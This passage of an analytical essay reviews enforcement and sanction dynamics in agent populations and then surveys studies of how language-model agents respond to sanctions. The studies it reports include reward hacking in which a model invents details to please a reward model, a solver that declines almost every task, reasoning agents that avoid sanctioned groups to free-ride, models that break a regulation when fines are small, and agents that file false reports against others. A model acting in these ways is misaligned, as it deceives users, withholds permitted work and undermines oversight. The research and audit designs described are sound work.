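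When all 100 agents are violating, the enforcer needs at least 26 sanctions a round to restore compliance, because q must exceed 0.25. Once fewer than 60 agents violate, 15 sanctions a round are enough again, and eventually none are needed. According to a survey that Mahmoud and colleagues cite, enforcement both motivates agents to adopt a new norm and keeps them obeying it afterwards. In this example, adoption takes more sanctions a round than upkeep.

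A surge that is barely large enough takes more sanctions in total than a larger one. Suppose 99 agents violate, one complies, and their numbers change according to the replicator equation, with one unit of time per round. With 26 sanctions a round, it takes about 38 rounds and 980 sanctions to reduce the number of violators to 60. With 40 a round, it takes about 5 rounds and 210 sanctions. The smaller surge is slow because violators at first lose only about 0.05 each on average, so they have very little reason to switch.

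Acting early also saves effort. With V violators, the enforcer needs more than V/4 sanctions a round to reverse the trend, so 17 are enough at 65 violators. In *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman (2016) similarly find that when a policy change makes cigarette smuggling more rewarding, enforcement has more impact before the illegal market has grown than afterwards. Their study received funding under a contract with the tobacco company Altria, which has an interest in stricter enforcement against smugglers, but they state that the funders had no role in the writing.

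### When exploration removes the bad outcome

The replicator equation moves agents towards whichever action earns more, however small the difference. Softmax agents respond more gradually, and the higher the temperature, 1/β, the more randomly they choose. If they know the true average reward of a violation at each moment, the population can rest only where

x = 1 / (1 + exp(-(g - q(x)s)/temperature)).

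Solving this equation for the 100 agents and 15 sanctions gives the following outcomes.

| Temperature | Low-violation outcome | Tipping point | High-violation outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.25 | almost 0% | none | none |
| 1 | 5% | none | none |
| 2 | none | none | 46% |

At a temperature of 0.1, both outcomes persist. If each agent chooses independently, the number of violators in the collapse varies by only about 1.4 either side of 98, so the population has practically no chance of reaching the tipping point by accident.

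At a temperature of 0.25, only the compliant outcome remains. Even if everyone starts out violating and a violation earns 0.4, each agent has a 17 percent chance of complying in the next round. The remaining violators then each bear a larger share of the sanctions, which makes violating less attractive. If agents respond to the previous round's rewards, the violation rate falls from 100 percent to 83, 75, 69, 63, 55, 41 and 13 percent, and then almost to zero. Widespread violation stops being self-sustaining once the temperature reaches about 0.18.

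More randomness in agents' choices helps compliance only up to a point. At a temperature of 1, agents still violate 5 percent of the time, although every violation brings a sanction. At a temperature of 2, they respond so weakly to rewards that 46 percent violate, and the enforcer can sanction only a third of the violators.

Agents that learn from their own outcomes can only estimate the true average reward, and their estimates lag behind changes in q. The collapse would therefore disappear at a different temperature for them, and a population that should recover could take much longer to do so.

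### Concentrating scarce sanctions

An enforcer without the capacity for a surge can still bring a population out of general violation by concentrating its sanctions on some offenders. In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argue that if potential offenders are sufficiently deterrable, a higher probability of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment inflicted by tipping a population from its high-violation equilibrium to its low-violation one. They also propose dynamic concentration, in which the enforcer focuses on a subset of offenders until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to widen the group.

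With 15 sanctions, the enforcer could ignore half of the 100 agents and concentrate on the other 50. Each of those 50 then faces a sanction probability of 0.3, above the threshold. Once they comply, only 50 violators remain, fewer than the 60 at the tipping point, and the enforcer can go back to assigning sanctions at random.

When agents have to learn the odds of punishment, an enforcer can gain compliance faster by dealing with smaller groups in turn. Suppose value learners have a learning rate of 0.1 and start by valuing a violation at 1. In a group of 50, where the chance of punishment q is 0.3, their average estimate falls below zero after 18 violations. In a group of 25, q is 0.6 and the estimate falls below zero after 6. The enforcer could therefore bring two groups of 25 under control, one after the other, in about 12 rounds, compared with 18 for a single group of 50. Both figures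 assume that q stays at its starting value, but in practice it would rise as members began to comply.

Announcing the order of punishment can work even faster, at least for agents that reason about each other. Kleiman gives an example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Complying with a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. Al chooses first, and Bob sees Al's choice before making his own.

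If both violate, each has a 50% chance of punishment and loses $7.50 on average, which is less than the $10 it costs to comply. Bob will therefore violate if Al does. Al can foresee this, so both violate and the enforcer punishes one of them every round.

Now suppose the enforcer announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al is certain to be punished if he violates, so he complies. Bob would then be the only violator and would be punished, so he complies too. The enforcer has the same capacity as before but never has to use it. The argument extends to any number of people if the enforcer lists them in order, because nobody wants to be the first violator on the list.

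For that to work, everyone must believe the announcement and expect the others to act on it. Simple value learners can't read announcements, so the order would affect them only through the sanctions they experienced. Kleiman offers two programmes as evidence that the principle is feasible: HOPE, a probation programme, and a drug crackdown in High Point that relied on few arrests.

Kleiman's four principles of enforcement are communication, predictability, swiftness and concentration. He includes communication because offenders may not notice even a large change in the probability of punishment. The review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* also treats direct and explicit communication with offenders as a key part of such programmes. It quotes the criminologists Zimring and Hawkins, who suggested viewing a deterrent threat as "a form of advertising". With a believable warning,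 a learner can discover that q has gone up after committing fewer violations.

In the simulation from Kleiman's later book, also called *When Brute Force Fails*, the offenders learn from experience. *Crime*, samil's Matlab program based on that model, quotes its rules. Each week some probationers violate, and their officer can punish at most eight of them. A probationer becomes more likely to violate after each unpunished violation and less likely after each sanction. When more than eight violate, some go unpunished and become more likely to violate again, which can keep the weekly number above eight.

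Kleiman points out that if the enforcer fixes the punishment per crime instead of its total capacity, total punishment usually rises and then falls as enforcement gets stricter, because great leniency and great strictness both lead to few punishments. Softmax agents show the same pattern. With a temperature of 1, a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, 100 agents receive about 6 sanctions a round at q = 0.1, about 14 at q = 0.4 and about 5 at q = 1. An enforcer that moves from leniency to moderate strictness will therefore punish more people, and might wrongly conclude that deterrence isn't working.

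### Rewarding compliance first

A fixed number of sanctions gives agents the strongest incentive to comply when few violate, whereas a fixed number of rewards does so when few comply. *First carrot, then stick* uses this asymmetry in a model of cooperation under replicator dynamics with a fixed incentive budget per head. The best policy in the model starts with rewards and shifts to punishment as cooperation spreads.

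Suppose the enforcer of the 100 agents can hand out 15 incentives a round, each a reward of 4 for complying or a penalty of 4 for violating. While fewer than half of the agents comply, it rewards compliers chosen at random. The average reward falls as more agents comply, but with 50 compliers it is still 60/50 = 1.2, more than the gain of 1 from violating. Once half comply, the enforcer switches to punishing violators, and the 50 violators lose an average of 1.2 each. The average incentive to comply never drops below 1.2, so 15 incentives a round are enough to move the population from general violation to full compliance.

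With rewards alone, compliance would stop spreading at 60 agents, where the average reward just equals the gain from violating. It would never start spreading with punishment alone. The comparison assumes that a reward costs the enforcer no more than a penalty, which is doubtful when the reward is money.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

When peers enforce the rules, the capacity to punish depends on how many agents are willing to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his simulation, a violation earns the violator 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. A punishment takes 9 points from the violator and 2 from the punisher.

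Each population had 20 agents. An agent's boldness determined how readily it committed violations, and its vengefulness was the probability that it punished a violation it saw. More successful agents left more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random mutations.

Suppose each of the 19 other agents has an even chance of seeing a violation and punishes with probability v if it does. A violator then receives 9.5v punishments on average, and violating loses points once v is above about 3.5 percent. Violations are therefore easy to deter, but the second-order free-rider problem remains because selection favours agents that leave the punishing to others. This lowers v, and when it has fallen far enough, bold agents do well.

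Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a norm of punishing anyone who lets a violation go unpunished. As before, the penalty is 9 points and imposing it takes 2 points from the punisher. If each of the 18 remaining agents has an even chance of noticing an agent's leniency and then punishes it with the same probability v, the lenient agent expects to lose 81v points. When v is above about 2.5 percent, this is more than the 2 points it saved by not punishing.

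This result is a tipping point. If agents are vengeful enough to begin with, leniency is a losing strategy and vengefulness spreads. If their initial vengefulness is below 2.5 percent, letting violators go is still the better choice, so the metanorm can only sustain a habit of punishing that already exists.

The metanorm also depends on agents being equally vengeful toward violators and lenient witnesses. An agent that punished violators but never punished leniency would save points without risking a penalty, since no agent in the model punishes that omission. If such agents could appear, they would spread and the metanorm would stop working.

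Axelrod ran five populations for 100 generations under each set of rules. The norm collapsed in some of the populations without metanorms but became established in all five with them. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and found that they could get the opposite outcome by running it for longer, changing some parameters slightly, or replacing some of its more arbitrary assumptions.

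The payoffs suggest one reason a longer run might end differently. When almost nobody violates the norm, there is almost nothing to punish and no leniency to penalize, so vengeful and lenient agents earn nearly the same. Random mutation can then gradually lower vengefulness. If vengefulness drops below the tipping point before the next wave of violations, the metanorm no longer protects the norm.

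### When agents respond only to their neighbours

In all these models, any agent can meet any other. In *Understanding Recurrent Crime as System-Immanent Collective Behavior*, Perc, Donnay and Helbing (2013) instead placed agents on a square grid, where each interacts with its four nearest neighbours. Every agent is a criminal, an inspector or an ordinary person who neither offends nor inspects.

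A criminal takes g from each ordinary neighbour and gets g - s from each neighbouring inspector. Inspectors lose k by inspecting and gain r for each criminal neighbour. Agents learn by imitation. A randomly chosen neighbour copies an agent's strategy with a probability that rises smoothly with how far the agent's payoff exceeds its own, so it usually copies a more successful agent but sometimes a less successful one.

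The simulations began with equal numbers of all three types. The grids had between 200 and 1,600 agents along each side, which makes up to about 2.5 million agents, and some runs took a million rounds to settle. Perc and colleagues found four possible outcomes:

- When temptation and inspection costs are both low, the three types chase each other in cycles.
- With high temptation and moderate inspection costs, ordinary people disappear, and criminals and inspectors coexist.
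- High temptation combined with high inspection costs leaves only criminals.
- At moderate inspection costs and low temptation, everyone can become an inspector, provided the reward for a catch is not too large.

The cycles arise because each type has an advantage over one of the others. Criminals exploit ordinary people and spread among them, inspectors spread among criminals by collecting rewards, and ordinary people replace inspectors because inspecting lowers an inspector's payoff. On a large grid, these cycles move through different areas at different times, so crime keeps returning to each neighbourhood even though the overall crime rate changes little.

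A small increase in the cost of inspection can eliminate crime, but a further small increase can leave only criminals. With g at 20 percent of the fine and r at 50 percent, all three types survive while an inspection costs less than about 56 percent of the fine. Inspectors take over completely between about 56 and 61 percent, and criminals take over completely above 61 percent.

The outcome depends on which type dies out first. If criminals eliminate the ordinary people while enough inspectors are left, the inspectors then defeat the criminals. If ordinary people displace the inspectors before the inspectors form large enough clusters, no inspectors remain to stop the criminals.

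Nobody commits a crime in the all-inspector outcome, but everyone keeps making inspections that lower their own payoff and find nothing. This state lasts only because agents do nothing but imitate each other, as in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations.

Perc and colleagues also replaced some links between neighbours with links to random agents elsewhere. Once between 5 and 10 percent of the links were random, the local waves merged into swings that involved almost the entire population, and two of the three types suddenly died out, leaving only ordinary people in one example and only criminals in another.

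The paper offers the model as an explanation of why crime recurs and cites American robbery rates, which rose from the 1960s, fluctuated around 200 per 100,000 people for two decades and fell in the 1990s. But many explanations could fit one long rise and fall, and the paper doesn't try to reproduce the timing or size of the changes in its simulations. The simulations are better evidence that the effect of enforcement can depend on who interacts with whom than that this mechanism drives actual crime rates.

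### Enforcers that adjust to violations

An enforcer that can change its effort could remove the tipping point. In the 100-agent example, it could keep q at 0.3 by imposing 30 sanctions when everyone violates and 3 when ten agents do. An enforcer limited to 15 sanctions could raise the penalty instead. With 100 violators, q is 0.15, so any penalty above about 6.7 makes violating unprofitable. Once fewer than 60 agents violate, the enforcer can lower the penalty to 4 again.

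Adjusting the penalty can also calm the cycles of the inspection game. Suppose the penalty s(x) rises with the violation rate, while the inspector's payoffs stay fixed. Violations then follow

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(g - q·s(x)).

When violations rise above the equilibrium rate, the penalty goes up immediately, before inspectors react. This damps the swings, and the population settles at the equilibrium if it starts close enough. But the adjustment doesn't lower the equilibrium violation rate, which is still k/r because inspectors are indifferent at that rate.

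*Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists’ Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* compared fixed and dynamic penalties in simulations of a similar game. At each of three penalty levels, fixed penalties produced cycles and dynamic penalties produced a stable mixture.

| Penalty level | Fixed: centre of the cycle (violation, enforcement) | Dynamic: stable mixture (violation, enforcement) |
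|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38%, 83% | 67%, 100% |
| Middle | 30%, 63% | 40%, 90% |
| Highest | 25%, 50% | 34%, 74% |

The paper recommends dynamic penalties to reduce violations and stabilize enforcement, but its figures support the claim about stability better than the one about violations. Higher penalties went with fewer violations under both schemes. At every penalty level, however, the dynamic scheme settled at more violations and more enforcement than the centre of the corresponding cycle under fixed penalties. A likely reason is that the coefficient that makes the penalty vary also reduces it below its nominal level.

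Higher penalties can also discourage agents from taking part. Cardoso and Oliveira (2009) consider this problem in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, where software agents make contracts and may break them if that is profitable. Their framework adapts its sanctions to secure compliance, but every increase makes signing a contract riskier. The enforcer therefore has to weigh the violations it prevents against the contracts that agents no longer make. The violation rate alone would not show this loss, because agents who stop making contracts commit no violations.

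*Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) simulates agents that adjust how heavily they punish others. It compares punishment that only reduces reward with punishment that also includes a message that the act broke a norm. Adding the message produced cooperation more effectively and with fewer resources, and made the population better able to withstand sudden changes. This result depends on agents that can represent a norm and understand the message, so it doesn't apply to a learner that receives only a numerical reward.

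Enforcers can also vary how closely they monitor. *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities*, by Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2015), studies this from the violator's side. The agents started without knowing how likely detection was and used reinforcement learning to find out. They learned that violating earned more under lax monitoring, and violating gradually became less attractive as monitoring intensified. An enforcer that changes its monitoring therefore has to allow agents time to notice.

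Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), combines adaptive detection, penalties and direct control in one system for populations of learning agents. The system tracks a statistic for each norm, such as the inequality of rewards, and adds up the amounts by which it exceeds a normal level. It raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold. The threshold rises after an alarm and falls slightly otherwise, so that false alarms stay close to a chosen rate.

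After an alarm, the system estimates how much each agent contributed to the problem and reduces that agent's reward in proportion. In the proposed design, the reduction lasts 25 steps. If an agent keeps offending, the system installs a "policy patch" that overrides its forbidden actions. The system can also weaken communication links between agents suspected of collusion.

The main experiments used populations of 10, 50 and 100 agents in two games, one about sharing a limited resource and the other about contributing to a common pot. In the resource game, an agent violates the norm by taking close to the maximum. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and each run lasted 2,000 steps. The table gives violation rates for the resource game in one standard setting without deliberately hostile agents.

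| Method | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Detection and extra penalties | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Detection and overriding actions | 41.1% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Full system | 41.1% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Fixed limit on all agents' actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The extra penalties had practically no effect, and the whole improvement came from overriding the agents' actions. Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough to achieve the system's global goals, but the results in this setting contradict that. The penalties may have been too small, or the agents may have had too little time to learn from them, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that a supervisor can prevent some violations by overriding agents' actions, but provides little evidence about whether adaptive sanctions teach agents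 to comply.

Even with the full system, the population ended up mixed, and most agents' behaviour had changed little. The fixed limit produced higher compliance and total reward at all three sizes, but it requires a designer who knows in advance which actions to block and can control every agent.

Across 324 combinations of settings, the full system had fewer violations than PPO alone in 96 percent of cases, with a median reduction of 11.9 percent. Total reward rose by a median of 0.4 percent. However, the system sometimes distributed the resource less equally. With 50 agents in the standard setting, the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, rose from 0.141 to 0.156. The computing and communication the system needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

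Alqithami also presents a theorem that is supposed to keep the long-run violation rate below one whenever penalties outweigh what an adversary can gain. The bound is

aH/(λH - G),

where a is the permitted rate of false alarms, H the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ the penalty per step and G the adversary's maximum gain. With a = 0.05, H = 25 and a total penalty that exceeds the gain by 1, the bound is 1.25. A violation rate can never exceed 1, so in this case the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 10 percent, the total penalty would have to exceed the gain by 12.5.

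The benefit also shrank in larger populations. With 200 agents and no hostile ones, the full system reduced violations by 6.2 percent relative to PPO alone, but by only 1.5 percent with 500 agents.

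## Do language-model agents respond to sanctions in the same way?

A sanction can change what a language model writes in three ways. During training, it can alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes, so that the punished behaviour becomes less likely in every later conversation. After training, the weights stay fixed, but an agent can still adapt to a record of past sanctions if its context, the text it has to work from, includes one. The agent loses that adaptation if the record drops out of the context. An agent can also reason from a stated rule or penalty before anyone has been punished.

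A language-model agent is doing reinforcement learning, in the sense used so far, only when sanctions change its weights. An agent that complies because its instructions mention a fine has no value estimate to update, so the formulas for learning rates and exploration don't predict what it will do.

### Sanctions during training

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent mild sanctions with rare severe ones while training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. A second model, the reward model, scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Training can exploit a reward model's blind spots. This one scored confident details higher, and the trained model came to invent details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97 percent of test questions.

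Wang and colleagues use "rent" to mean the part of an answer's score that its real quality does not justify. They measured rent by comparing the score with the average score from two larger reward models, which they treated as the answer's true quality. An audit replaced the answer's score with this average and imposed a fine proportional to any rent above a tolerance. About one in ten of the model's original answers exceeded the tolerance. The audit probability multiplied by the fine rate was always 1.

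| Condition | Audit probability | Fine rate | Answers judged better than the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | none | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |

Frequent, mild audits produced better answers than rare, heavy ones, but for a different reason than with a single value learner. Each training step pooled 512 answers, so even the rare audits checked about ten per step, and early in training about one of those would have led to a fine. The model therefore didn't go through long runs of unpunished violations. Rare audits caused trouble because one heavily fined answer could dominate a whole update. Training compared each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same request, and the largest shortfall was 28.7 under the rare audits,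 7.5 under the frequent ones and 1.3 without audits.

The experiment is weaker evidence about deterrence than the table suggests. Rare severe audits cut the share of the score gain that was rent from 41 to 20 percent, so they discouraged the punished behaviour even though the answers barely improved. Frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, whether or not it was fined. Wang and colleagues concluded that deterrence explains most of the effect because fine-free audits added only 1.4 percentage points, but they ran that test at an audit probability of 5 percent. At 20 percent, audits correct four times as many scores. If the benefit grew in proportion, it would be 5.6 points, more than the entire gain from frequent audits.

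In another condition, audits targeted answers that the reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold. This would fit a model learning to avoid a predictable rule, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a solver that wrote programs and an auditor that checked them. They model the interaction as a version of the inspection game. If false alarms carry no penalty, the game has the same equilibrium as before, in which harsher penalties for the solver reduce only the audit rate.

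Because training changes both models gradually, Agarwal and colleagues added a controller that kept adjusting the rewards and penalties instead of waiting for an equilibrium. This reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52 percent compared with the best alternatives they tried. When they trained the solver without an auditor, it learned to decline almost every task, much as Neufeld's rule-first agent stayed in its starting position. The controller chose among whole reward schedules, so the results don't show whether the probability or the severity of a penalty mattered more.

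### Working out a norm from other agents' sanctions

*NormGym* tests adaptation within the context. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out a hidden norm while running its own errands. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't rely on customs it saw in training. Some forbid a zone or a door, and others require agents to alternate moving and waiting, queue in a zigzag, or take seats in a certain order.

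At each step, the newcomer writes down its current belief about the norm. Its context holds the last ten steps and a lasting record of the violations it has seen. After 200 steps, it can no longer revise its belief and must act on it in new episodes. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes its errands without any violations.

Enforcement is as informative as possible because every violation brings an immediate, public sanction and no compliant act is sanctioned. The sanction probability q is therefore 1, and the false positive rate f is 0.

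| Agent, on a layout it has seen before | Finished without a violation | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 3–50% |
| Deep Q-networks | 8–13% | 11–16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out what the norm was. The human figure overstates typical human performance because it uses the best performance on each of 25 norms. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3 percent on unfamiliar layouts, only slightly worse than on familiar ones.

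The deep Q-networks are ordinary reinforcement learners that use a neural network to estimate values. Each trained on one norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed all its errands. With the penalties, it completed 11 percent of them, so it seems to have learned to avoid errands as well as violations.

The language models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps and then stalled, although the agents kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. An agent's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this belief for 56 steps while other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned, and revised it only after it was sanctioned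 itself. Those moves would be strong evidence against the belief even if enforcement were uncertain, because if only 5% of violations were sanctioned (q = 0.05), the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about 1 in 7,000.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learners, these models had evidence from other agents in their context, but they mostly failed to use it. Reinforcement learning on related exercises helped a little. A 4-billion-parameter model practised choosing permitted actions and judging whether other agents' actions were allowed, and its score on norms it had not trained on rose from 0 to 13.7 percent. It still hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

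### Agents that can choose whether to face sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The game multiplied each pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members.

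If all seven agents are in the same group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7 of a token to its contributor. An agent therefore gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If each of the other six agents assigned it one punishment token, it would lose 18 tokens, making free-riding unprofitable.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
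|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, generally contributed less than the others. The o1-mini agents avoided the sanctions instead of adjusting to them. They chose the group without sanctions 72 percent of the time, and one reason they gave was that contributing nothing there maximized their own payoff.

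The table doesn't show that punishment made the other models cooperate. GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone, and none of them were free-riders, but it's unclear whether they contributed because others could punish them or would have done so anyway. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Within the o3-mini family, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as the reasoning setting went from low to high, although the high setting had only one run and its agents earned the least.

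Repeated games may reveal little about how language models adapt if the models keep one strategy throughout. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) studied Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. People usually start a public goods game by contributing about half their tokens and contribute less over time. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but an explicit final round did not make them stop contributing. Teo concludes that a model picks a strategy to suit the general type of game and keeps it. That may not hold for newer models, which revised their beliefs after their own sanctions in *NormGym*.

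### Reasoning from a stated penalty

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve language models the job of buying office supplies. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the regulation saved $2,400. Some prompts mentioned no penalty, and the rest described one of three levels of enforcement.

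| Stated chance of an audit | Fine | Deterrence threshold, g/s |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | $2,400 | 1 |
| Possible | $4,800 | 0.5 |
| Likely | $7,200 | 0.33 |

When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small, unlikely fine lowered compliance in seven models and left it at 100 percent in the other five. Compliance fell most in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100 to 34 percent, and returned to 100 percent under the large, likely fine. When the prompt said only that the state had enacted a regulation, the small fine lowered compliance from 93 to 40 percent in Kimi K2.5 and from 60 to 8 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast.

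A simple value learner could not react this way, because adding a sanction can only lower the average reward of a violation. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. On this account, a stated fine turns a prohibition into a price. A simpler possibility is that a model told only that a regulation exists assumes ordinary enforcement, and the words "being flagged is unlikely" lower its estimate of q. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

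The experiment also can't separate the effect of the probability of punishment from the effect of its severity, because both rose together. Each trial ended once the model recommended a supplier, so no model ever paid a fine or got away with a violation. The results therefore show how the models respond to odds described to them, but not how they would respond to odds learned from experience.

When the fine was small, news that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. Weighing the fine against the saving does not explain this increase. On the stated figures, even if the $2,400 fine were certain, it would only cancel the saving, and the certified suppliers were also slower and of lower quality. The news may have led the models to treat the rule as serious, which would be closer to following a norm than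 to calculating costs. News that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant in only two models.

Sanctions also had less effect when the request was urgent. With the milder wording, the small fine and a pressing deadline, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time. Explicit instructions to obey the law regardless of the user's request restored full compliance in only one model.

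In the diner's dilemma study by Warnakulasuriya et al., the prompt also specified how to respond to punishment. Groups of agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each had an incentive to order the expensive meal. Some agents had instructions to order it until another agent punished them, and to order the cheap meal from then on. Others had instructions to punish those agents, and some of these punishers also punished agents that failed to punish. The model, Llama 3 70B, followed these strategies without error.

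After each meal, a separate formula set the probability that an agent would copy another agent's strategy, which was higher if the other agent had scored better. The agents that ordered expensive meals until punished took over the population when the prompt did not specify the penalty. These agents disappeared when punishing took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the target.

Raising the penalty from 3 to 6 made no consistent further difference, probably because the copying formula already gives a high probability of copying at 3. If one punishment is the only difference between two agents' scores, the punished agent has a 95 percent chance of copying the other at a penalty of 3 and a 99.8 percent chance at 6. The study had only six runs of eight agents, one for each combination of starting population and penalty, and its authors call the results preliminary. The prompt supplied the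 strategies and the formula determined how they spread, so the study shows that a language model can act out a theory of punishment, but not whether it can learn from punishment.

As of October 2026, no experiment appears to have separately varied the probability and severity of the sanctions a trained language-model agent receives when it repeatedly breaks a norm.

### False reports between agents

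In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, language-model agents can trigger sanctions by reporting each other. To create the norm-breaking half of each population, the researchers either used aggressive prompts or trained a model on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code.

In the social media market and the chatbot contest, false reports caused the simplest rule, which acts on any single report, to remove compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. The agents' training on bad material had not involved reporting. In the third environment, a shared fishery, the same agents mostly reported accurately, probably because a competitor that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting it accurately.

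Having a small language model check each report improved the results in every setting, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another. Removing agents that filed false reports stopped the repeat filing, but it also removed compliant agents that had made an honest mistake.

Ye and Steinhardt's most robust design instead gives each agent a reliability score, which starts at two thirds. In the basic version, the score after v accurate and n false reports is

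(2 + v)/(3 + v + n).

When agents report someone, their scores add up, and a check takes place only once the total reaches two thirds. In the escalating version, each false report counts more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second counts as 6 and the third as 9.

| False reports so far | Basic score | Accurate reports needed to recover | Escalating score | Accurate reports needed to recover |
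|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Under the basic version, an agent can keep filing false reports if it also files enough accurate ones. Escalation makes this harder with each false report. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism wrongly removed about half as many compliant agents as the simplest rule did, while catching the same share of violators. The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

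These experiments test the enforcement mechanisms more than they test whether sanctioned agents learn. A removed agent takes no further part in the game, so it cannot change its behaviour in response. The remaining agents could have learned from the removals, since their context covered the last five rounds, but Ye and Steinhardt compared which agents each mechanism removed and how much checking it required, not whether the remaining agents became more compliant.
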